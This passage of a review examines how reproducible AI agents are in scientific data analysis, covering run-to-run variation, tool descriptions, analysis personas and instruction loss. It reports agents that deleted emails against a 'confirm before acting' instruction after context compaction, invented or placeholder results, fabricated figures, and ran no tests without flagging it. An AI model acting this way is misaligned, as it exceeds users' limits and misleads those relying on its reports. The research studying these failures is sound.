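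This differs from Yagubyan's finding that order is stable, perhaps because one to three calls leave little to rearrange. Order can matter a lot in data analysis. For instance, scaling a spectrum to its maximum and then subtracting a background gives a different curve from subtracting the background first.

Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether the same task succeeded in each of five runs. If a fraction $p$ of the runs succeed, the task's outcome consistency is $(2p-1)^2$. This equals 1 when all five runs succeed or all five fail, and drops to 0.36 when four succeed. Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem.

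In Mehta's experiment, four models each answered 200 questions ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. The questions required finding and combining facts from several documents, and the agents had only three tools. Over the ten runs of each question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 distinct sequences of actions, GPT-5 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B 4.2. In a smaller test at temperature zero, Claude and Gemini repeated the same sequence in all five runs of each question, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 sequences and Llama 2.3.

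Here too, models were more accurate when they behaved consistently. Accuracy was 82–87% on questions where a model used at most two sequences, and 41–65% where it used four or more. Hard questions cause both errors and variation, which explains part of the gap. A model can also repeat the same mistake. On 5.5–10% of the questions, depending on the model, it used only one or two sequences and its most common answer was wrong.

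Benchmark averages tend to hide this variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools and images, repeated its full test three times with GPT-5.4, and the overall success rate had a standard deviation of only 1.21 percentage points. When one task goes from failure to success and another does the reverse, the average stays the same. A scientist with one dataset has only one task, so a stable average gives little assurance that repeated runs will agree.

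The variation can be large on real scientific data. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds 16 image-analysis tasks from published biology studies and scores agents' output files from 0 to 1 against the published results. Six agents, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, ran each task three times. In 40% of agent-task pairs, the score differed by more than 0.2 between identical runs. Run-to-run variation accounted for six times as much of the variance as the choice of agent. The scores measure results rather than traces, so they don't show which decision caused each change.

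Clearer requests may not always improve results. When Pan and colleagues replaced the short requests in BIABench with detailed protocols by an image-analysis expert, the average score barely changed. With one inexpensive model, the protocol raised the score for tracking bacteria from 0.32 to 0.94 but lowered the score for counting cells from 0.83 to 0.42. Each figure is the average of three runs, so some of this could be ordinary variation. Still, the results suggest that a more precise request can make an agent follow a method that it executes badly.

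*Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads about an experiment, writes a research plan, writes analysis code and fits physical models to the data. The researchers tested planning separately from execution, using measurements of light from defects in diamond and silicon carbide. They first gave the agent the same description 30 times and compared the plans with the F1 score, which is twice the number of shared items divided by the total number of items in the two lists. Two plans that each propose five models and share three would score 0.6.

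With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the proposed physical models had an average F1 of 0.64 for the diamond experiment and 0.84 for silicon carbide. The methods for fitting and comparing those models scored 0.58 and 0.66. The newer Claude Fable 5 was hardly more reproducible, scoring 0.61 and 0.86 on models and 0.66 and 0.68 on methods. The papers the agent read varied even more, with F1 scores between 0.30 and 0.41.

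Kleidermacher and colleagues then kept one plan fixed and had the agent run the analysis 35 times. With Sonnet, the middle half of the fitted values spanned less than 1.8% of the median for every diamond parameter and less than 0.06% for silicon carbide. That range leaves out the extremes, and a few of Sonnet's silicon carbide fits were far from the rest. Still, fixing the written plan seems to remove most of the variation in this case.

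Runs of other agents can also produce similar numbers while making different decisions. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes six runs given the same instructions, data and toolkit. The toolkit lacked some of the tools the task required. Five runs wrote their own and agreed closely on the 12 quantities that all five recovered. The sixth tried to write the tools but failed, and recovered only eight of the 14 quantities requested. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly on six benchmarks and found that improvements from routine engineering were stable, while those that depended on a new insight varied more.

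### How small differences add up over many steps

Suppose an analysis has ten steps and an agent makes its usual choice at each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that it follows the usual path all the way is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Two separate runs would both follow that path only about 36% of the time. For a single run to follow it 95% of the time, the agent would have to make the usual choice at each step about 99.5% of the time.

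The steps of a real agent are not independent. If each of ten steps matches 95% of the time, the whole path can match anywhere from 50% to 95% of the time. It matches 95% of the time if all the deviations fall in the same 5% of runs, and 50% if no run deviates more than once.

Early choices push the figure towards the top of that range because they influence later ones. Mehta attributes repeated errors to an early wrong action that commits the agent to a wrong path. For example, an agent that omits the background subtraction at step 2 may then choose a different curve at step 3 to account for the background. More runs would match completely than the 60% suggests, but a run that deviates would differ in several places. A research plan has the same effect, since one decision at the start settles many later ones.

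How often runs follow the usual path also depends on how much consistency varies between tasks. Suppose an agent makes the usual choice at each step 100% of the time on half of its tasks and 90% of the time on the other half. The average is still 95%, but the agent completes the usual ten-step path about 67% of the time, because it always does so on the first half and does so about 35% of the time on the second. Error messages can also bring a run back to the usual path, as when a tool rejects an invalid window and the agent tries again with the usual one.

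Mehta found that questions with longer paths had more distinct sequences (a correlation of 0.51), but length doesn't explain all the variation. On programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 53 steps on average and Llama 28, yet Llama's number of steps varied almost four times as much relative to its average. The 60% is best treated as a warning about long workflows, and a laboratory that needs the actual figure can measure it by repeating its own workflow.

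### How tool descriptions influence the choice

A model normally can't see a tool's code. It chooses tools and arguments based on each tool's name, schema and description in ordinary language, all of which the agent software adds to the prompt. A poor description can therefore lead the model to choose the wrong tool or arguments, even when the tools work correctly.

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 856 tools on 103 MCP servers and found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions. In 56%, the tool's purpose wasn't clearly stated. One of their examples is a stock price tool whose description calls for either "period" or "start and end", but doesn't define start and end as arguments or give a date format. When a user asks what happened around last March, the model uses "period" and downloads several years of prices.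 When the description names both dates and their format, the model requests only the dates it needs. A vague description of a fit window could cause the same kind of error in a spectrum analysis, and the result might still look reasonable.

Hasan and colleagues then used language models to write fuller tool descriptions and tested agents with them. The success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but performance got worse in 16.67% of cases. The agents also took about two-thirds more steps. Extra steps give repeated runs more chances to diverge, although the researchers didn't measure consistency.

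*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested selection more directly by changing only the descriptions of ten kinds of server and keeping their code the same. The model selected a tool 17.8% of the time when its description clearly stated what it does and when to use it, compared with 6.2% when it didn't. The difference was 14.2 percentage points for very short requests such as "Read file" and 9.5 points for detailed ones. A vague request gives the model less information, so the description has more influence.

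They also took groups of five real servers that do the same job and improved the description of one server in each group. The model chose the improved server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. They tested only GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, and replaced the tools' names with random codes. Current models that are shown informative names may depend less on the descriptions.

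The five servers in each group were roughly interchangeable, so choosing a different one did little harm. But two peak-fitting tools may use different curves or windows, in which case choosing a different tool changes the method. This variation isn't inevitable. Adamidis and colleagues cite a system with fixed tools for which three models made the same selections every time, even at the maximum temperature. But if a developer rewords a tool's description, even without changing its code, an agent that used to select the Voigt tool may start selecting the Lorentzian one.

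## How different analysis choices change the scientific result

A different tool or setting matters to a scientist if it changes the answer. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander followed such differences through a routine piece of data work. They took 12 yearly files of public appointments in New Brunswick, a Canadian province, with 3,718 records in total, and described the job as a manager might describe it to a junior analyst. A model had to write code that would:

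1. combine the files into one table;
2. mark every appointment that repeated an earlier one, with the same person, position and organisation;
3. work out the share of reappointments for each organisation in each year;
4. fit a straight line relating that share to the number of appointments;
5. plot the result.

Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google attempted the task ten times at each of four temperatures and in each of two prompting styles, for a total of 480 attempts. In one style the model wrote a single program for the whole job, and in the other it wrote a separate program for each step.

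Analyses written as a single program finished more often than those run step by step, where a failure at one step stopped all the later ones. Gemini Flash 3 completed all its single-program attempts but none of its step-by-step attempts, because it mishandled a file path at step 2 each time, causing a crash that is easy to notice.

### Which records count

The runs that finished differed mainly in how they prepared the data. Some programs left out whole files or read the years differently. They also sorted the records and broke ties differently, which changed whether an appointment counted as the first or as a reappointment.

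Another difference came from the 1.5% of records (about 56) that name no organisation. When pandas, the usual Python library for tables, groups rows by organisation, it drops rows where that field is blank unless the programmer tells it not to. A program that first replaces the blanks with "Unknown" keeps those rows and treats them as one more organisation. The regression has roughly 200 data points, one per organisation per year, so this decision alone can add or remove up to 12 data points.

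The resulting slopes fell into clusters that differed in size and even in sign. The conclusions varied less, and most runs found no clear relationship. Their t-statistics (the slope divided by its standard error) were close to zero, as in an analysis by a human. But a few single-program runs had t-statistics large enough for a researcher to report a significant relationship. Some estimates led to different conclusions even at temperature zero.

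Cui and Alexander tested whether each file had the right columns, data types and ranges of values, and almost all did. But reappointment rates of 0.20 and 0.24 would both pass these tests, so the differences showed up only in the comparison with the human analysis. Exact matches were rarest at steps 2 and 3, and when a model's reappointment rate differed from the human's, it was nearly always lower.

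This is one task on one dataset, and the human analysis is a point of comparison rather than the truth. The models also had to write their code in a single attempt. An agent that could run its code and inspect the table might have noticed a missing file, but it would also have had more decisions to make.

### Agents that can revise their work

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave agents that freedom in 4,946 runs. The agents worked on three questions:

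- whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players;
- whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, using data from a randomised trial;
- whether the policy views of people who watch more television news match their stated ideology more closely.

For each question, the researchers had every agent estimate the same quantity. Otherwise, two agents might have disagreed only because one reported an odds ratio and the other a risk difference.

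The study used four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models) and five personas, which are instructions that give the agent an attitude. One persona was neutral, one told the agent to doubt the hypothesis and one told it to expect the hypothesis to be true. The other two told the agent to search for supporting evidence, and the stronger of these added that it didn't matter how. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then audited the full transcript of every run and rejected runs with invented results, an estimate of the wrong quantity or no measure of uncertainty. About two-thirds of the runs (3,303) passed.

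Even among the runs that passed, estimates for television news ranged from negative to positive. These runs also differed in the number of control variables, the type of regression, the standard errors and how they pooled election years. The share of runs that reported support for the hypothesis was higher under the strongest support-seeking persona than under the doubting one, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programming. The difference between merely doubting the hypothesis and merely expecting it to hold was modest.

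Auditing narrowed the gap in conclusions but didn't close it. The auditor rejected 21–23% of runs under the three milder personas and 53–57% under the two that searched for support. In under 1% of analyses, the agent reported the direction of its result backwards. The auditor didn't reliably catch these errors, but a simple check of the sign fixed them. Sonnet also audited its own runs and rejected 18% of them, the lowest rate of the four models. Its analyses may have been better, or it may have accepted analyses that resembled its own more readily.

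Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, later analyzed the code from 204 of Sonnet's red-card runs. The decision most closely tied to the verdict was how to estimate the standard errors. This choice can change whether the result is statistically significant without changing the estimated bias. Together, all the decisions they examined predicted only about 29% of the variation in verdicts.

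### One hundred analyses, one report

Scientists usually see only the analysis that somebody chose to report. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, also recorded the analyses that agents discarded. They picked four disputed questions, about how immigration relates to support for welfare, coffee to health, social media to teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria to body weight. For each question, they wrote two opposing personas and ran 20 agents with each persona. Each agent fitted ten statistical models per round for ten rounds, looking at the results before starting the next round. It then chose one of its 100 specifications (complete sets of analysis choices) as its finding.

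Human research teams with known views on immigration had already analysed the same survey data, so their results provide a benchmark for the immigration question. They estimated how support for government welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams differed on average by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of support. The gap between the two groups of agents was 0.020, which is 72% of the human gap when calculated from unrounded figures.

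Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which destroyed any real relationship with welfare attitudes. The agents' gap shrank to 0.008 but didn't disappear. Since no real relationship remained, the choice of analysis must have produced the remaining disagreement.

The pro-immigration and anti-immigration agents started from nearly the same estimates in round 1, but their estimates diverged as they saw results. One important choice was how to measure immigration. Specifications that used the number of immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative estimates, while those that used yearly arrivals tended to give positive ones, and pro-immigration agents used arrivals more often. The agents also interpreted results differently. An anti-immigration agent took a negative estimate as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent with much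 the same estimate attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. The gap widened further when the agents each chose one final specification.

Most of the final analyses passed review. An AI reviewer, GPT-5.4, found no major error in 137 of the 160 (86%). People with PhD-level training in statistics reviewed a sample of 40, with three reviewers per analysis, and a majority passed 31 of them (78%). These pass rates are fairly uncertain, because the human reviewers often disagreed with each other and the AI matched their majority on only 28 of the 40. The reviewers read a summary about as detailed as a published methods section, so they could judge whether the chosen analysis was defensible but could not tell that it was one of a hundred.

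A stated belief may not be enough to cause this. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, both newer models, on the same immigration data. When they told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for welfare, the average estimates hardly moved. The difference may come from the models or from the set-up. Miao and colleagues reminded their agents of their perspective before every round and made them pick a single result, which gave a belief many more chances to have an effect.

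When Alizadeh and colleagues explicitly asked two agents for the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the request affected one much more than the other. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, although its estimates barely changed. It mostly stopped citing any rule for what would count as support. Codex declared the hypothesis supported in only 5 runs, up from 3. A laboratory that compared only the estimates from two runs would miss such a change in the conclusion.

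### Where a result sits among the alternatives

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value (short for multiverse value), which measures how often other reasonable analyses of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A p-value instead measures how often new data, analyzed in the same way, would give a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect.

If $t_0$ is the reported result and $T(A)$ is the result of an analysis $A$ drawn at random from the acceptable ones, then

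$$m = 2\min\{\Pr[T(A) \le t_0],\ \Pr[T(A) \ge t_0]\}$$

The formula takes whichever tail is smaller and doubles it, as a two-sided p-value does.

Nobody can list every acceptable analysis, so Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value with Agentic Bootstrap, which resamples analyses rather than data as the ordinary bootstrap does. A language model writes personas with opposing and neutral views, several agents analyze the data under each persona, and the software logs every specification they try. Reviewers remove specifications with major errors. The m-value is twice the fraction of the remaining specifications whose results are at least as extreme as the reported one, on the same side of the distribution.

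Suppose the student with the photoluminescence spectra reports an exponent of 1.30 with a standard error of 0.10, and claims that brightness grows faster than in proportion to power. Her estimate is three standard errors above 1, so the p-value is about 0.003. Agents then produce 200 acceptable analyses of the same spectra. Of these, 196 give an exponent below 1.30 and four give 1.30 or more:

$$m = 2 \times \min(0.98,\ 0.02) = 0.04$$

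If the true exponent were 1, measurement noise would rarely produce her result, but few other analyses would produce it either. The estimate of $m$ is rough, with a standard error of $2\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98/200} \approx 0.02$ if the 200 analyses are independent, and larger if many come from the same few agents.

A result with a low m-value can still be correct. Most of the agents may have drawn one line through all the points, including those where the signal saturates. The student's fit with two power laws would then fall in the tail because it reflects a better understanding of the material.

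For the immigration question, 60 agents produced about 6,000 specifications for around $100, and 4,392 passed review. The middle 95% of these ranged from strongly significant negative effects to significant positive ones. Measured by effect size, that range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the usual interval left out most of the uncertainty.

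Miao and colleagues placed 897 specifications from 42 human teams in this distribution. If the human specifications were random draws from it, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

It could also mean that people use methods that agents rarely try. About a fifth of the human specifications used families of statistical models that the agents never did. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) found a wider gap in finance. There, 58% of human teams used an approach based on relative changes, but none of 150 agents did, perhaps because of how the instructions described the task. Rebuilding the immigration distribution with Codex gave very similar m-values, which suggests that the choice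 of model made little difference. But two models can overlook the same method, so it makes sense to treat a low m-value as a reason to look more closely at an analysis rather than as evidence of misconduct.

### Human teams disagree too

Human analysts produced this kind of variation before language models did. In the original red-card study, 29 research teams analysed the same data, and 20 found significant evidence of bias while nine didn't. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference. The teams were competent, and they disagreed because the question left them many choices about how to analyse the data.

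Repeated runs can expose existing uncertainty. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for a fund that follows the S&P 500 index and asked, among other things, how its trading volume had changed. Agents that counted dollars found growth of about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variation in the answers. Both findings can be true because the share price rose over the decade. A researcher who ran one agent would get only one of these answers and might never learn that "volume" was ambiguous.

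This low cost also makes it easier to mislead. The human study that Gao and Xiao imitated took 343 researchers and about 27 person-years, while their version took 25 hours and cost $1,558. In the immigration experiment, one agent tried 100 specifications in about 15 minutes for $1.68. Of the specifications that passed review in that experiment, 29% had a positive estimate. Someone who wanted a positive estimate and drew ten of these specifications at random would find at least one about 97% of the time ($1 - 0.71^{10}$), and could publish it with clean code and a defensible method.

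If a researcher runs an analysis forty times and reports every run, readers can see how fragile the conclusion is, but they can't if the paper includes only one run picked from the forty. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish their exact prompts and the spread of results along with the code. Keeping the discarded analyses on record also lets others check how the reported run was selected.

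### When to run many analyses and when to fix one

Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis many times, with models from at least two providers, and reporting the distribution of results. This suits questions where several methods are defensible and there is no strong reason to prefer one, as is common with observational data. The researcher should choose the number of runs beforehand and report all of them, since deciding when to stop after seeing the results can also select for favorable ones.

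Ten runs may be too few, because if a model makes some alternative choice 10% of the time, ten independent runs will miss it 35% of the time. Thirty runs will miss it 4% of the time. Adding a second model can do more than adding runs, because each model tends to favor certain choices. Gao and Xiao found that 87% of their Sonnet agents measured market efficiency with one family of statistics, while every Opus agent used another. When they tried OpenAI's Codex, 34 of 35 agents measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents.

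It is better to group runs by the analysis choice that separates their results before summarising them. Averaging a 6.1% rise with a 4.6% fall is not meaningful when one is measured in dollars and the other in shares. The most common result is not more trustworthy for being common, because its frequency mostly reflects which analysis the model tends to choose.

Gao and Xiao suggest a more systematic method than repeated sampling. One agent lists the possible choices for a study, a second rejects the invalid ones before anyone has seen an estimate, and a fixed script runs the combinations that the second agent selects. They applied this to ten published papers at a median cost of $56 each. The method reproduced the original estimates in every case, but the share of alternative analyses that kept both the direction and the significance of the main result ranged from zero to 78% across the papers.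 A language model still writes the list of choices, so the list could differ on another run. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used a similar approach but ran each paper only once, and it acknowledges that it can't measure how much the results would change on a repeat.

Fixing one analysis in advance is better when there is a scientific reason to choose it, or when the aim is to compare samples or test a prediction. The student should choose her curve and window before she sees next month's exponent. She should also write down what result would count as a difference, because Claude Code's verdicts changed most when that rule was missing.

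A written method can narrow the range of results, as the fixed research plan did for Kleidermacher and colleagues. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card study and let them depart from it for good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure. The test covered only one well-documented analysis, but it is easy to repeat with others. A wide spread of estimates would suggest that the description leaves out details that affect the result.

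A laboratory can also name one analysis as the main one in advance, then run the others to see how much the result depends on that choice.

### Agreement between runs

Thirty runs of a model can all give the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 50 answers at a time from each model on difficult multiple-choice science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but runs of one model still share its misconceptions.

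Using different models helps less than one might expect. On one benchmark in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, at least about double the rate expected by chance. Errors were more alike among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models acting as judges were about as correlated when they came from different providers as when they came from the same one. A second provider is still worth using because it may reveal a choice that the first never makes, but agreement between the two providers' models is weak confirmation.

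The runs must also be independent. Gao and Xiao had to isolate their agents after some found and copied others' output in trial runs. When the researchers later showed each agent the five top-rated reports, the spread of estimates within some groups of methods fell by 80–99%. The agents seem to have imitated the reports rather than reasoned about them. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Written reviews from other AI agents had almost no effect on the spread.

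A better test is to give the agent data for which the right answer is known. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex answer a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets on a scale from 0 to 100. It answered each question 100 times with the real data and 100 times after they had shuffled every column separately, which removes any relationship between columns. Only five datasets, including the red-card data, gave a consistent "yes" that was clearly different from the answers on shuffled data. On a dataset about schools, the agent leaned towards "yes", with an average of 56, but its answers overlapped too much with those it gave on the shuffled version.

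The student could do the same by shuffling the laser powers among her spectra. Brightness should then have no relationship with power, and the fitted exponents should scatter around zero. If an agent still reports an exponent near 1, something in its method is creating the result. The test wouldn't catch an agent that consistently fits the wrong peak, because that peak may also grow with power in the real data but not in the shuffled data.

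## Why instructions given in conversation do not guarantee behaviour

Telling an agent not to change its method usually helps, but it doesn't guarantee the behaviour the way a setting in a program does. The student with the photoluminescence spectra could begin every session with "Always fit a Voigt curve in a 40-nanometre window," and the agent could still use a different curve or window.

The model receives the instruction as more tokens in its prompt. These tokens change the logits of whatever comes next, which makes some choices likelier than others. (A persona shifts an agent's conclusions in the same way.) Suppose the model is choosing between two curves at temperature 1, and the instruction widens the gap between their logits by $\Delta$ in favour of the Voigt curve. If $p$ is the probability of choosing it, then

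$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = e^{\Delta}\,\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

If the two curves were equally likely before the instruction and $\Delta = 4$, the instruction raises the probability of the Voigt curve from 50% to 98.2%. Over 50 independent fits, there would still be about a 60% chance that the agent uses the wrong curve at least once. Greedy decoding would choose the Voigt curve whenever its logit was higher, but the rest of the conversation also affects the logits, and a long error message or a paper about Lorentzian fits could eliminate the difference.

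A program can stop when its input breaks a rule. If the fitting routine contains the line `if curve != "Voigt": raise ValueError`, it stops whenever it receives any other curve, regardless of what was said earlier in the conversation.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a test of ContextCov, a system that turns a software project's written rules into checks that run outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with these checks and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. Even with the checks, compliance was below 100%, perhaps because software can't turn every English rule into a reliable test.

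### Details that nobody stated

When an instruction leaves a choice open, the model makes that choice itself, often without mentioning it. Even the strongest models do this. *ScienceIDE* (2026) reviewed 358 attempts by Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra at 85 hard tasks in scientific software, and 125 of the attempts failed. With the tasks weighted equally, mismatches with the conventions of the existing code accounted for 71.4% of Fable's failures and 64.9% of Astra's.

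Some of these mismatches were tiny. In MITgcm, which simulates oceans and atmospheres, all four attempts at one task rebuilt nearly the same table of coefficients but truncated one coefficient, and a simulated tracer drifted from the reference result. In PLUTO, an astrophysics code, nine failed attempts replaced a natural logarithm with a base-10 logarithm in a routine that wasn't part of the task. People who work with such code every day may not think to mention these conventions, just as the student had never written down her moving window.

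The output often gives no sign that anything went wrong. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 failed runs of a data-analysis agent and found that 405 (70%) returned normal-looking but incorrect results. In one run, the agent combined two tables with an inner join, which keeps only the rows that match in both. The join ran successfully but dropped a year of data.

### A plan spread over many messages

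Researchers often give a model incomplete instructions and add the missing details later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured how this affected the models of the time. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, and split each into short pieces, which a simulated user revealed at most one per message. Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models ten times on each instruction, in more than 200,000 conversations.

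Laban et al. found that models performed 39% worse on average when an instruction was split across several turns of conversation than when they received it all at once. Across repeated runs of the same instruction, the 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew by 112%. The models could still do most of the tasks on a good run, but their performance was much less reliable.

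Models often answered before they had enough information, guessed the missing details and built on those guesses. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. With the temperature set to zero for both the model and the simulated user, good and bad runs still differed by around 30 points.

Laban and Hayashi also tried repeating the information, using two models and four of the tasks:

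| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in its original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

These models are now old, and later work suggests the problem is at least partly fixable. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to models misreading what the user wants rather than to a lack of ability. *Found in Conversation* (2026) largely closed the gap in small open models by training them on their own answers to complete instructions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026) tested models that look up documents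 before answering. Most still did worse when a question arrived in pieces, but at least one kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

A scattered plan is a problem for people too. After a long discussion, the choice of curve may be in message 3, the window in message 17 and a correction to both in message 31, so two colleagues could read the same chat and reconstruct different methods. The scores in the table suggest that collecting everything agreed so far into one message and starting a new session with it is an easy remedy.

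### Corrections that leave the old plan behind

Starting a new session matters because a correction such as "use height, not area" leaves the student's earlier request in the context, along with the code and results it led to. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when all the pieces of a task arrived in one message, but only 76.6 when the same pieces arrived together at the end of a conversation. The model had all the information both times, so the difference came from the earlier messages, which included its own premature answers.

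Models can also break working code when requirements change. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 programming tasks, each with eight rounds of requests. Depending on the model, the code for 40–73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later rounds rarely restored it.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually finished only about half of the chains. They finished fewer than two in five without missing a request or breaking an earlier test along the way. The study attributes this to agents building on mistakes they hadn't noticed. Agent-written code that had passed verification was nearly as good a starting point as human code, which strongly supports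 checking each step before starting the next.

An abandoned plan can also remain in a file. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes an experiment by Xu and Wu in which two coding agents followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that matched the project's code from 4.2% to 91.4%, but a researcher has to know that the file and the code conflict before writing such a sentence.

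### Instructions that disappear from long sessions

Compliance can decline even while an instruction is still in the context. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), agents tended to follow a simple instruction less often as they wrote more code within a session. The organisation of the instruction file had less effect on compliance.

Compaction can remove an instruction because the agent continues from a summary of the session written by a model. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that several widely used agent frameworks do this by default, and that what survives depends on what the summarising model treats as important. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the software may still store the full history, but the agent stops acting on it. A researcher could therefore find an instruction in the log that was missing from the model's context when it chose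 what to do.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, posted that she had told OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to "confirm before acting" and then watched it rapidly deleting her inbox. The incident comes from outside science, but it led Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) to run an experiment, reported in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until they told it to. They ran 100 sessions with gpt-oss-120b, an open model, compacted each one after 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions.

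The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30. The summary left out the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these. It also deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Losing the instruction explains most of the deletions, but having it in the context did not always prevent them.

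The researchers then placed 15 different instructions in long histories and tested several ways of compacting the histories. On average, 17% of the instructions survived. Instructions about how the model should reach its answer survived least often, and "fit a Voigt curve" is an instruction of this kind. Marking an instruction as important helped somewhat, raising survival from 9% to 22% in one set-up. Most of the summarising models were small or fairly old. The one commercial model, GPT-5.4 mini, kept between 6.7% and 98% of the instructions, depending on the type of history.

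Wang and colleagues also had a small model copy standing instructions from the user's messages into a separate list, which the software attached to each summary. More than 90% of the instructions then survived, and the model chose the compliant answer in 93–96% of test questions. This is a large improvement for very little computing time, but it still does not guarantee that the model will follow the instructions.

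### What an agent does after an error

An ordinary script stops when it can't find a file or a library, while an agent tries something else. That flexibility is part of what makes agents useful, but an agent may also replace a failed Voigt fit with a Lorentzian one and still deliver a finished plot.

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents explicit methods from 20 published biology studies, including the software, parameters and filters to use. The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced on average 48% of the requested outputs closely enough to preserve their main scientific meaning. An AI judge labelled what went wrong in each run. Made-up or placeholder outputs, incomplete data and failed software installations were especially common in the lowest-scoring runs. Some agents may have invented output because the real analysis wouldn't run, though the labels don't show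 which happened first.

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 85 published claims, and the best set-up reproduced 53% of them. The main causes of failure included departures from the original method, incomplete procedures and fragile execution. In many tasks the agents had to reconstruct the method from the paper, so some departures may have been caused by gaps in the paper's description rather than by agents reacting to an error.

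Sometimes the agent never sees an error. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined 94 runs in which an online data service returned an empty result. The agents tried a different search term in only 11 of these runs, and the new term never helped. Most answers were suitably cautious, but 28% wrongly reported, without any caveat, that there was nothing to find, and 12% contained an invented figure. One agent answered that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies, a figure from the model's training, not the service.

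The agent can also accidentally hide an error from itself. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), an outdated file contained an instruction for Claude Code to run tests from a folder that no longer existed. Claude Code passed the output through a second command that shortens long text, and the shell reported that this second command had succeeded. In 64 of 80 runs, at least one such call ran no tests, and the agent never flagged this as an error. It still fixed the bug in nearly every run, so the harm was small, but it could be greater in a laboratory that relies on a test to catch a bad calibration.

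A researcher can tell the agent to stop and report whenever a step fails, but the model may not follow that instruction either.

### What skill files and system prompts can do

Researchers can avoid repeating instructions by putting them in a file. Many coding agents read a project file, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of every session. A skill file holds instructions for one kind of task, such as analysing spectra from a particular instrument. A system prompt gives the model the same instructions for everyone who uses a service.

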